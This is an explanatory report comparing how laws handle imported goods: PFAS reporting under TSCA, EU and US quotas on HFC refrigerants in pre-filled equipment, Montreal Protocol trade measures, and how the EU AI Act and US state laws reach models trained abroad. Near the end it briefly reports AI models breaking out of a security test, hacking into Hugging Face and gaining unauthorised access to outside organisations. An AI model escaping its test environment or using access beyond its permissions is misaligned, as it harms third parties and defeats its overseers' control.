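Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), often called "forever chemicals", are a large group of synthetic chemicals found in products such as firefighting foam, coated clothing, cookware and electronics. In December 2019, Congress amended TSCA to make EPA collect data from everyone who had manufactured a PFAS in any year since 2011. The resulting rule, EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2023), covers imports and production from 2011 to 2022 and has no minimum quantity or concentration.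 EPA knew of 1,462 chemicals that met its definition of PFAS.

The agency refused to exempt imported articles. It argued that other TSCA reporting rules already exempted them, so another exemption would prolong the gaps in its knowledge of PFAS. It also knew of no similar source for the data.

#### What importers had to find out

The rule requires a company to report what it knows or can reasonably ascertain, including what a reasonable company in the same position would know. The company does not have to test its products, but it must search its own files and may also have to phone or email its suppliers. If a reasonable search finds no sign that its articles contained PFAS, it does not have to report, though EPA encourages it to keep a record of the search.

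Article importers who cannot complete the standard form may use a shorter one. On it they report the quantity of the article, such as the number of vehicles, instead of the quantity of PFAS, which EPA acknowledged it would have preferred. If a company reports importing 20,000 cars with a certain PFAS in a seal, the agency learns where the chemical is, but not whether the total is 20 kilograms or two tonnes.

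These allowances weaken the argument from ignorance as a complaint about fairness, because the rule does not punish a company for failing to report what it could not have found out. They also mean that EPA gets less information where companies know least.

#### From $10.8 million to $843 million

When EPA proposed the rule in 2021, it estimated that the rule would cost industry $10.8 million. By late 2022 it had raised that figure to $876 million, partly because it had since estimated how many companies import articles containing PFAS. The final estimate was $843 million, or $800 million if future costs are discounted more heavily, and about 11.6 million hours of work. The $843 million is 78 times the first estimate, although both versions of the rule covered articles.

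EPA assumed that only 10% of the small importers that searched their records would find anything to report. If each search cost $5,000, for example, companies would spend $50,000 on searches for every importer that had something to report, not counting the cost of filling in the forms. When EPA reconsidered the rule in 2025, no company had submitted data that could test the 10% assumption.

The burden argument is therefore stronger here than in the case of PIP (3:1), but some of the cost comes from the design of the rule. Companies had to look for well over a thousand chemicals in up to twelve years of past imports, and some of their suppliers had gone out of business. A rule about future imports would let companies use purchase contracts to ask suppliers about these chemicals. A quantity threshold would spare the smallest importers, although a company may have to do much of the search before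 it knows it is below the threshold.

### The 2025 proposal to exempt article importers

In November 2025, under a new administration with a policy of deregulation, EPA proposed to reverse its position. Its *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Data Reporting and Recordkeeping* (2025) would exempt all imported articles, PFAS at concentrations below 0.1% in other products, and several other categories. EPA estimated that the changes would save industry $786 million to $843 million, close to the whole estimated cost of the 2023 rule. About nine tenths of the savings would go to small businesses. EPA gives no separate figure for articles, but article importers probably account for most of the savings.

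The main argument is that importers are unlikely to have the information. EPA notes that they would have learned little about PFAS during those years from American safety data sheets or notices under REACH. It says that the EU began adding certain groups of PFAS to its Candidate List only in 2019, but ECHA listed PFOA, one of the best-known PFAS, in 2013. EPA's general point still holds, because many PFAS were never on the list. American importers' knowledge also seems to depend partly on European rules, because a factory that has to answer questions from European customers can give American ones the same answer.

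EPA also argues that it would still learn about PFAS in articles, because companies that make PFAS in the United States or import them in bulk must report how their customers use them. This argument is less convincing, because an American PFAS manufacturer can describe the jackets its own customers coat but has no reason to know about a jacket that a foreign mill coated with foreign PFAS. The exemption would remove the reports most likely to cover that jacket.

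#### The legal argument

In the proposal, EPA also argues that it never had the authority to include article importers, because Congress required reports from anyone who manufactured "a chemical substance that is a" PFAS and did not mention articles that contain one. But a PFAS inside a jacket still fits that wording, and importing counts as manufacturing under TSCA. EPA would also continue to require reports on PFAS in imported mixtures, even though mixtures, like articles, only contain the substance.

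A mercury case shows how a court might view such an exemption. Congress had told EPA to compile an inventory of mercury supply, use and trade, and the agency exempted importers of assembled products with mercury in their components. In 2020, in *NRDC v. EPA*, a federal appeals court struck down that exemption. In its proposal, EPA argues that PFAS are different because Congress did not ask for an inventory of them or specify how the agency should use the data. The two laws do differ in this way, but the PFAS provision requires reports from "each person" who manufactured the chemicals, which makes a broad exemption harder to defend.

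The proposal bases the exemption for articles on importers' lack of knowledge, the cost, and the limits of EPA's authority. It does not argue that articles cause little exposure, though it makes that argument for some other categories, such as intermediates that never leave closed equipment.

### The position in late 2026

Companies were originally due to start reporting on 12 November 2024. EPA moved the start to July 2025, then to April 2026, and in April 2026 postponed it a third time. Reporting will now begin on 31 January 2027 or 60 days after the revised rule takes effect, whichever is earlier, according to Bergeson & Campbell. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Scale Back TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule*, the April decision changed only the timing and left the exemption for imported articles to a later rule.

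These delays are weaker evidence about importers than the PIP (3:1) delays. *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline* (Borst, 2026) attributes them to EPA's outdated reporting website, which could not handle the expected number of submissions. Congress provided $17 million in 2025 to update the system. Including article importers presumably increased the number of submissions, but a better website would have solved this problem without an exemption. On 5 August 2026, the Senate voted 48 to 50 against a Democratic resolution to undo the latest delay.

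EPA does not appear to have finalised the exemption by 20 November 2026, when Bergeson (2026) reviewed the rule's status in *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* Until EPA does so, the 2023 rule still covers article importers. With about two months left before the latest possible start date, an importer has to decide whether to pay to search its records from as far back as 2011 or wait for an exemption that would make the search unnecessary.

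## Refrigerant quotas and equipment imported already filled

REACH's notification duty and the American reporting rules mainly collect information, so an exempt import leaves the regulator knowing less. An exemption does more damage when the law caps the total quantity of a substance, because uncounted imports can push the real total above the cap. The EU has had such a cap since 2015 for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), synthetic gases used in many air conditioners, refrigerators and heat pumps. For the first two years, the cap applied to gas imported in cylinders but not to the same gas inside an imported air conditioner.

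### A cap measured in warming

HFCs replaced refrigerants that destroy the ozone layer. They do little harm to ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, so the EU sets their cap in tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) equivalent, which is the weight of a gas in tonnes multiplied by its global warming potential (GWP). GWP is the warming a kilogram of the gas causes over 100 years compared with a kilogram of CO2. The refrigerant R410A has a GWP of 2,088 and the newer R32 has one of 675. Tonnes of CO2 equivalent reflect the harm much more closely than the plain tonnes used in REACH.

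Under the current rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2024), a company that produces or imports HFCs may place them on the EU market only up to its quota. The Commission allocates quota every year, mostly according to what each company sold in recent years, and charges €3 for each tonne of CO2 equivalent. A smaller reserve goes to newcomers and to companies that want to expand. Some HFCs need no quota, including those intended for destruction, military equipment, making other chemicals or etching semiconductors.

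The cap is about 42.9 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year in 2025 and 2026. It falls to about 21.7 million a year from 2027, 9.1 million from 2030 and zero in 2050. *A Concise Guide to the EU F-Gas Regulation* (2026), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, puts the cut between 2015 and 2030 at 94.8%, while the 2014 regulation had planned 79%. The cap was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2024 because it began to include the gas in medical inhalers, according to the European Environment Agency's *Hydrofluorocarbon phase down in Europe*. The Commission must release extra quota, up to 4.4 million tonnes a year in 2025 and 2026, if a severe shortage of gas endangers the EU's targets for installing heat pumps.

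### Gas inside the machine

Suppose that in 2016 a company imported a tonne of R410A in cylinders and sold it to a Spanish factory, which put one kilogram into each of 1,000 air conditioners. The company would have needed quota for 2,088 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. If a Chinese factory had filled 1,000 identical units and a European retailer had imported them, nobody would have needed quota, although the same tonne of gas would have ended up in European homes. The Chinese factory's advantage would have grown as the cap tightened and gas became more expensive in Europe.

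The 2014 regulation closed this gap from 1 January 2017 by barring anyone from placing refrigeration equipment, air conditioners or heat pumps filled with HFCs on the market unless the quota system accounted for the gas in them. The European Commission's *Information for importers of equipment containing fluorinated greenhouse gases on their obligations* (2016) explains that the phase-down could not meet its environmental objective if companies could import unlimited HFCs in equipment. The 2024 regulation keeps the rule and has applied it to inhalers since 2025.

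Equipment importers do not receive quota for this purpose, so they need an authorisation, which is an agreement to use part of the quota of a company that produces or imports the gas itself. The quota holder enters the amount in an online registry, now part of the Commission's F-gas Portal, and the importer accepts it there. The quota holder has then used up that part of its quota and cannot sell gas under it. Gas in imported machines therefore counts towards the same cap as gas in cylinders and reduces how much can be sold in cylinders.

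A small importer may find it hard to negotiate with a chemical company, so the rules let someone else negotiate instead. A foreign manufacturer, for example, can obtain one large authorisation and divide it among the companies that import its machines. Each importer can use its share but cannot pass it on. This also suits the manufacturer because it knows exactly how much gas it put into each unit.

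Importers can avoid needing an authorisation in two main ways. They can choose equipment that does not use HFCs, or they can import HFC equipment empty, usually with harmless nitrogen in the pipes, and have an installer fill it with gas bought in the EU. The second option removes the paperwork for the importer but does not weaken the cap, because whoever sold the gas to the installer needed quota for it.

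### From one kilogram to the quota needed

The European Commission gives the example of a shipment of 1,000 split air conditioners (which have an indoor and an outdoor unit), each containing one kilogram of gas.

| | R410A | R32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas in each unit | 0.001 tonnes | 0.001 tonnes |
| Global warming potential | 2,088 | 675 |
| CO2 equivalent per unit | 2.088 tonnes | 0.675 tonnes |
| Authorisation for 1,000 units | 2,088 tonnes | 675 tonnes |
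| Quota holder's fee at €3 a tonne | €6,264 | €2,025 |

The fee comes to about €6.26 for an R410A unit and €2.03 for an R32 unit. The importer may pay the quota holder much more, because the market price of an authorisation depends on how scarce quota is. An authorisation for 1,000 R410A units would cover 3,093 R32 units, so importers benefit from switching refrigerant even without selling fewer machines.

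For small split units, the choice in this example no longer exists. Since January 2025, a separate ban has kept new single split systems off the market if they contain less than three kilograms of an HFC with a GWP of 750 or more. The ban covers units that use R410A but not those that use R32, though importers of R32 units still need an authorisation.

### Declarations, auditors and customs

An importer has to sign a declaration that the quota system covers the gas. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2155* (2025) contains the current form, which offers three grounds. The first is an authorisation for the full quantity. The second is that the gas had been placed on the EU market before it was exported and put into the equipment at a foreign factory. The third is that the equipment had already been on the EU market with the gas inside and has come back.

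The second and third grounds could let companies avoid the cap by exporting gas and importing it again. Gas that a company supplies in bulk for direct export needs no quota, so if an importer could describe that gas as already counted, it would enter Europe without ever having used any quota. The importer must therefore hold a statement from the company that first sold the gas, confirming that it reported the gas as placed on the EU market and did not claim the export exemption.

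If the gas was not on the EU market before the factory filled the equipment, an independent auditor must check the importer's records every year. The auditor compares the authorisations in the portal with documents on what the company imported, and sends the findings to the Commission. Before the goods enter, customs officers check that the importer named on the customs declaration holds the authorisation, and that the declaration gives the weight of the gas and its CO2 equivalent. The portal is designed to exchange this information with customs systems for each shipment.

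These checks are possible because importers can find out the type and weight of refrigerant in the equipment. EU law requires both to be on the label, and technicians need them to service the equipment. The bicycle importer in the earlier examples, by contrast, had to ask a supplier's supplier about a plasticiser that was not listed on any label. Refrigerants are also a small family of gases used in a few kinds of equipment, whereas substances on the Candidate List could be in almost anything.

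### What the quota still misses

The European Parliament and Council exempted companies that import less than 10 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year in equipment. An importer could bring in four of the R410A units without an authorisation, but a fifth would bring its total to 10.44 tonnes. REACH's one-tonne threshold also applies to each company, but the refrigerant threshold is tiny compared with the overall cap. Even if 1,000 importers each stayed just below it, they would add less than 10,000 tonnes, or about 0.02% of the 2025 cap.

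Finished foam is a larger exception. Manufacturers make some insulating foams from liquid ingredients called polyols, which suppliers can blend with HFCs in advance. The HFCs in an imported drum of this blend need quota, but those in a foam panel made abroad do not. The HFCs in the foam walls of an imported refrigerator don't need quota either, since the rule covers only the gas in its cooling circuit. As with the bicycle grip, the chemical escapes the requirement when it is imported in a finished product, though the EU limits this by banning some foams that contain HFCs.

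The quota holder uses up quota in the year it grants an authorisation, but the importer may bring in the machines years later, when the cap is lower. Authorisations did not expire under the 2014 regulation, and the 2024 regulation sets no expiry date either. The total over the whole period does not change, but imports in equipment in a single year could exceed what that year's quota would allow.

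European exporters have the opposite complaint. A group of trade associations objected in Eurovent's *Joint industry letter on pre-charged equipment exports* that equipment made in the EU for export used up HFC quota. The 2024 regulation still exempts exported gas only if it is not in products or equipment. A European factory that fills a heat pump for a customer in Morocco with gas from the EU market therefore bears the cost of the quota, while a Chinese competitor selling to the same customer does not, although both bear it when they sell in the EU.

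### Falling supply and smuggled cylinders

According to the recitals of the 2024 regulation, the supply of HFCs in the EU fell by 37% in tonnes and by 47% in CO2 equivalent between 2015 and 2019. The average warming potential of the gas therefore fell by about 16%. Most of the reduction in CO2 equivalent came from companies supplying less gas, and the rest came from gases with lower warming potential. The European Environment Agency reports that the quantity placed on the market has stayed below the cap every year since 2015. The quantity was notably high in 2014, the year before the cap began, probably because companies were building up stocks.

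All these figures come from company reports, so they leave out smuggled gas. Smugglers have good reason to prefer cylinders, because any installer can use them, whereas gas sealed in an air conditioner is hard to sell separately.

Some companies may also have obtained quota without being genuine gas traders. The 2024 regulation allows only one registered company at each address, treats companies with the same ultimate owner as one, and requires newcomers to have three years' experience trading chemicals or servicing equipment. Under the older rules, a newcomer that authorised an equipment importer had to physically sell the corresponding amount of gas, which prevented companies from requesting quota only to trade the rights.

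The EU bans disposable cylinders for nearly all uses. The official reason is that some gas always stays in them and later escapes. The ban also helps customs officers, because they can recognise an illegal cylinder without testing its contents. They must then have it seized.

The quota system for filled equipment is probably weakest where an importer never registers or understates the amount of gas. Auditors work from the records of the importers that hire them, so they cannot find a company that has not hired one. Customs officers can find such a company, but only if they realise that its goods contain HFCs. The reported figures also leave out this evasion, so it is hard to say how much gas enters this way.

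### Allowances and product limits in the United States

The United States caps HFCs under the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020, which cuts their production and consumption in steps to 85% below a historical baseline by 2036. A company must use up allowances issued by EPA to import HFCs in bulk. EPA's rules define bulk as gas in a container for transport or storage, such as a cylinder, and exclude gas in a manufactured product. An importer of 1,000 filled air conditioners therefore needs no allowances, as was the case in Europe before 2017.

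EPA limits products differently, through its October 2023 Technology Transitions rule, which caps the GWP of the gas in many kinds of new equipment, whether domestic or imported. The limit for home air conditioners is 700, which rules out R410A but permits R32, much as in the EU. Unlike the TSCA rules, which exempt most imported articles, this rule was written for finished products from the start.

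The American product limit does not cap the total amount of gas imported in equipment. If sales of imported R32 units doubled, the gas entering the country in them would also double, and no importer would break the rule. In the EU, the additional units would need their own authorisations, which would leave less quota for everyone else. A product limit is easier to enforce, however, because an officer only has to identify the gas and doesn't need to know how many units the importer has already brought in that year.

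The American limits are also less settled. In October 2025 EPA proposed to relax some of them, including those for supermarket refrigeration and cold storage, and to let installers use up R410A home systems made or imported before 2025. The phase-down schedule is harder to change because Congress wrote it into the Act. The phase-down has also led to smuggling, and in March 2024 federal prosecutors filed the first criminal case with charges related to the AIM Act, over refrigerants brought in from Mexico.

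### Who counts the gas under the Montreal Protocol

The American approach to allowances matches that of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its 2016 Kigali Amendment added HFCs. The treaty limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Its definition of a controlled substance excludes anything inside a manufactured product, so when a Chinese factory fills an air conditioner for export, the gas counts towards China's consumption and not the importing country's.

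As long as both countries have caps, this leaves no gap, because one of them counts the gas. But developing countries reduce their HFCs later than rich ones, so a factory there can fill machines for rich countries under a looser limit. The EU's rule goes further than the treaty by requiring quota for gas that the exporting country may already have counted.

A country outside the treaty has no cap at all, so its exports would escape both counts. The original protocol dealt with this in Article 4, which introduced trade measures in stages:

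- From 1990, members had to ban imports of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, the first substances the treaty controlled, from countries outside it. A ban on exports to those countries followed in 1993.
- In 1991, members agreed on a list of products containing these substances, including car air conditioners, refrigerators, aerosols, fire extinguishers and insulation panels. Members that had not objected had to ban imports of these products from non-members from 1993.
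- By 1994, members had to determine whether they could also ban or restrict goods made with the substances but not containing them.

The trade measures exempted any country outside the treaty that could show, with data, that it complied with the treaty's controls. A country therefore had to limit the substances to avoid the measures, and joining was only the usual way to prove that it did. South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and accounts of the treaty often cite the trade measures as one reason. Every country eventually joined, but the treaty also offered poorer countries money and extra time, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of trade restrictions contributed.

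### Goods made with the substances

The third measure mainly targeted electronics. Factories used a solvent called CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and it evaporated during or after cleaning. Making a computer in a country outside the treaty could cause large emissions at the factory, even if the computer contained no CFC-113 when it reached the border. Similarly, the chrome-plated tap contains none of the carcinogen used to plate it.

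In 1993 the treaty's members decided that banning or restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them was not then feasible. The main difficulty was detection, because a customs laboratory could not reliably distinguish a circuit board cleaned with CFC-113 from one cleaned with something else. A ban would also have had to cover a huge range of goods on the basis of documents from countries with no duty to cooperate. The benefit was shrinking too, because most major manufacturing countries had joined and members had agreed to phase out CFCs sooner. The decision therefore shows only that such a measure was not worth the trouble when few exporters were outside the treaty and their products carried no trace of CFCs.

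The United States already taxed such goods without testing them. From 1990 it taxed ozone-depleting chemicals, including any used to make imported products, even if none remained in the product. The Treasury published a table of the amount of chemical assumed for each type of product. An importer with adequate records could pay on the actual amount instead, and if neither figure was available, the tax was 1% of the product's value. Estimates worked for a tax because an error only made the bill somewhat too high or too low, whereas under a ban the same error would have kept out a product that complied or let in one that did not.

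From 2033, the treaty will ban trade in HFCs with countries that have not accepted its controls, but the EU will apply its own ban from 1 January 2028. The EU ban covers the gases and the equipment that contains or depends on them. It does not cover goods made with HFCs but not containing them, though the European Parliament and Council gave the Commission the power to write rules for those goods. The rules would also have to cover how to identify the goods, and the Commission must take into account any technical advice the treaty's members receive on that point.

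## How AI laws treat a model trained in another country

The American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals applied to solvent that a foreign factory had used to make an imported product, even if none remained in the product when it reached the border. The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) similarly counts all the computation used to train a model towards its threshold, wherever the computers were, once the developer supplies the model on the EU market. American AI laws have also used compute thresholds, but different events trigger their duties, and the choice of event largely determines whether a law covers a model trained abroad.

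### Training a model or supplying it

| Law | Compute threshold | What starts the duties | A model trained abroad | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" | Placing the model on the EU market, with notice due within two weeks of reaching the threshold or foreseeing it | Covered | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developing a model, or intending to | Not covered under the draft rule if a foreign company trained it outside the US | Revoked in January 2025 |
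| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | Training a model, or starting to, with some duties beginning at release | No exemption | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | Much as in California | No exemption, but the model needs a link to New York | Takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's 2023 order came closest to repeating the gap in chemicals law. It required companies to tell the federal government about their training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have applied this duty only to American companies and to people in the United States. A company in Singapore could have trained a model at home with 2 × 10^26 operations and sold access to it in Chicago without anyone having to report it. In the same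 way, a chemical plant that makes substance A abroad and ships only substance B to Europe avoids registering A. The order also told the department to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, but that would have missed any developer with its own computers. President Trump revoked the order before the draft rule became final.

California's law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold, and it does not require the training to happen in California. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A foreign developer that offers its model to Californians therefore seems to have the same duties as one in San Francisco, although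 a court might ask how strong the developer's connection with the state is. New York's legislature passed a bill covering models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and amendments later agreed with the governor brought it close to California's law.

Neither state law has an equivalent of the REACH importer. A Californian company that builds a foreign model into its product did not train the model and has no duties for it under California's law. If the foreign developer ignores that law, the state has no local company to hold responsible.

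### How the EU rule reaches foreign developers

The AI Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the law. They do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

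The EU's AI law applies to providers in any country. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for money or free. Placing a model on the market includes offering it through a website, an app, a download or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. If a developer uploads its model to another company's online repository, the developer, not the repository's owner, is the provider.

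Suppose a developer in Singapore trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it to Europeans as a chatbot. The developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Because training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most advanced models and could have a large impact on the EU, for instance on public safety.

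A developer in Singapore that plans to sell a model in Europe may have to notify the European Commission before training starts. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement.

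REACH's one-tonne threshold is based on how much of a substance a company makes in the EU or imports into it, whereas the AI Act's threshold is based on how much computation was used to train the model. The closest parallel in REACH, though not an exact one, is the rule on imported polymers, whose importers may have to register the monomers used to make them abroad.

The Commission may still impose the heavier duties on a model below the threshold by designating it as having systemic risk, based on its capabilities or impact. This power is similar to ECHA's power to order the registration of a suspicious substance in articles, except that the Commission's power does not depend on a minimum quantity.

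### When the developer rules out Europe

Suppose the same developer licenses its model to an American company, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in France. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market with the app, and the developer in Singapore is normally still the model's provider, even though it made the model available only outside the EU.

The developer can avoid this by excluding the distribution and use of its model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover systems that others intend to sell there. If the American company sells its app in France anyway, the European Commission considers that company to be the model's provider, with all of a provider's duties.

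The guidelines' reasoning is close to Advocate General Kokott's in the bicycle case. She held the bicycle's importer responsible for the grips because otherwise nobody in the EU would be, and the guidelines likewise aim to give every model used in the EU a responsible company. But REACH puts the duty on the importer from the start, even if the foreign moulder prints "not for sale in Europe" on its grips, while under the AI Act responsibility depends on such a notice. The company that takes over the duties under the AI Act can also be outside the EU, as in the translation app example, whereas a REACH importer is always inside it.

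### Licences that exclude the EU

Several developers already use such clauses. In December 2024, the Chinese technology company Tencent released the video model HunyuanVideo under a licence that did not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent (2025) used the same wording for an image model the following September. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also excluded the United States when it released its video model H3 in August 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한*. By December, the licences of recently opened models from Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent all excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to 凤凰网's *韩国网友不满* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news portal.

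That item attributes the exclusions to strict local regulation. The AI Act may be only part of the reason, at least for MiniMax. The company mentioned images of real people, copyright and content safety. Three film studios are also suing it in the United States over copyrighted characters.

The result for Europeans was mostly uncertainty. In the forum post *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could use Tencent's video model at all, or publish its output. Tencent has since removed the restriction for at least one model, Hy3. In *Thank you for the model and the license change!*, a European user, ilintar, thanked the company for listening to feedback.

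A company that builds a model whose licence excludes the EU into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider. It also has no licence to use the model there, a problem that bicycle importers don't face. A careful company will choose another model, so in practice the clause works more as a private import ban, which the developer can enforce through copyright, than as a transfer of duties. A careless company can still download the model as easily in the EU as elsewhere.

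An exclusion may also fail to protect the developer. MiniMax lets companies in the excluded places apply for a separate licence, and it sells access to H3 through its API worldwide. If H3 counts as a general-purpose model, selling API access in the EU places it on the market there and makes MiniMax its provider, regardless of the licence for the downloadable weights. Meta's licence for its 2025 Llama 4 models withholds rights from people and companies based in the EU, but lets Europeans use products that others have built with the models. That does not look like a clear exclusion of the EU market, so Meta would probably remain the provider when an American company sells such a product in Europe.

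### A provider without the training records

The company that takes over the duties for an excluded model may be unable to fulfil them. It would have to document how someone else trained the model and summarise data it has never seen. It could run its own safety tests, but it could not find out which books or websites the developer had copied, and a developer that avoids the European market has little reason to help.

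American article importers had the same complaint about PFAS, and EPA let them report only what they knew or could reasonably find out. The guidelines contain one similar allowance, which lets providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 omit information about training data that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, if they disclose and justify the omission. The European Commission makes no such allowance for a company that became a provider because the developer had excluded the EU.

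The developer's exclusion of the EU could make matters worse. The AI Act exempts providers of many open models from the technical documentation requirements, but only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. A licence that excludes the whole EU is unlikely to qualify. The guidelines do not discuss this case, but it seems that the company with the fewest records would have to produce all the technical documentation.

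Missing information also matters when a company modifies someone else's model. Under the guidelines, the company normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the Singaporean model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that cutoff is 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the Singaporean model would therefore become a provider only if it could not learn or estimate the original compute.

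For any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the true limit is higher than the substitute, so not knowing the model's training compute can add to a modifier's duties but never reduce them. This gives companies a reason to ask the developer for the figure or estimate it from the model file. A modifier still has less paperwork than a company that takes over an excluded model, because its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need only cover the modification.

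### Authorised and only representatives

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and responds to requests from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the law, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

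The AI Act's authorised representative has a similar name to the only representative under REACH but a different role. Appointing an only representative is optional and relieves importers of registration duties they would otherwise have. Under the AI Act the appointment is compulsory, and the provider remains responsible for its model. If the provider appoints nobody, no importer becomes responsible in its place, because the Act's duties for importers apply to high-risk AI systems and not to general-purpose models.

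Someone in Europe can therefore always be held responsible for an imported drum of solvent, but if a foreign AI developer doesn't appoint a representative, the AI Office may have only an address abroad. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the Office's first questionnaires that it expects providers to have a representative by now. Mätzler's company sells this service, so it benefits if providers believe this, but it also sees the questionnaires its clients receive.

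### Open models and downloads

The AI Act exempts some providers who publish their models' weights. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence, publish information on the model's architecture and use, and not charge for access. Even a clause requiring very large users to buy a separate licence disqualifies the model.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
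|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training data | Applies | Applies |
| Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Does not apply | Applies |

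All three exemptions normally end for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider persuades the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced. Constantin observes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that the exemption does not cover frontier models. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, and kept its stronger Muse Wonder closed. Constantin points out in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026) that the exemption rewards this split. A company also has commercial reasons not to give away its best model.

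The third exemption matters most for a foreign open model below the threshold. The developer still has to respect EU copyright law and publish its data summary, but it does not need a representative in the EU. Neither the repository nor a European who downloads the file and runs it unchanged is the provider. The complete, working model is then in Europe, like the plasticiser in the grip, but every duty for it falls on the developer abroad.

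Above the threshold, the developer has the full set of duties, but the Commission may have no practical way to enforce them, because a developer can give weights away without a European office, bank account or customers. Withdrawing an open model would also achieve less than withdrawing a bicycle, because people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using and copying them. A group that publishes a model outside any commercial activity might not be placing it on the market.

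### Models that stay inside a company

A developer could also keep its model in Singapore and let only its own staff use it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the law may never apply to a model that never reaches the market.

The guidelines limit this in two ways. Internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A foreign insurer that used its own model to decide Europeans' claims would be covered even if no customer used the model directly. The European Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one main training run as the same model, so an unreleased variant of a released model is subject to the same duties.

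A separately trained model that only helps its developer's researchers is harder to classify. Whether it is "essential" for a product may depend on how much of the next product it designs or codes. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that AI they use only in-house is out of scope. California addresses internal use more directly. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

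Even if the internal model is out of scope, something made with it can be sold in the EU. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The European Commission does not require providers to count the compute used to train the larger model. A company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it in its home country, and sell Europeans a distilled version whose own training took 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. The large model's compute is then not counted, just as substance A is not counted when only B is shipped, although the Commission could still designate the smaller model. A European developer could do the same, so this gap comes from the counting rule, not the border.

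Internal models became a pressing issue in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Andrš, a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that duties to control systemic risk apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus on how the Act's powers apply to models still in testing, because it is product legislation built around placing things on the market. The Commission's position is easy to defend if the developer later releases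 the model, but otherwise it depends on a broad reading of "placing on the market" that the EU's courts have yet to test.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have two extra years. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, access a model to test it, and require a provider to take measures against risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers technical talks with providers and may use these powers if talks are not enough.

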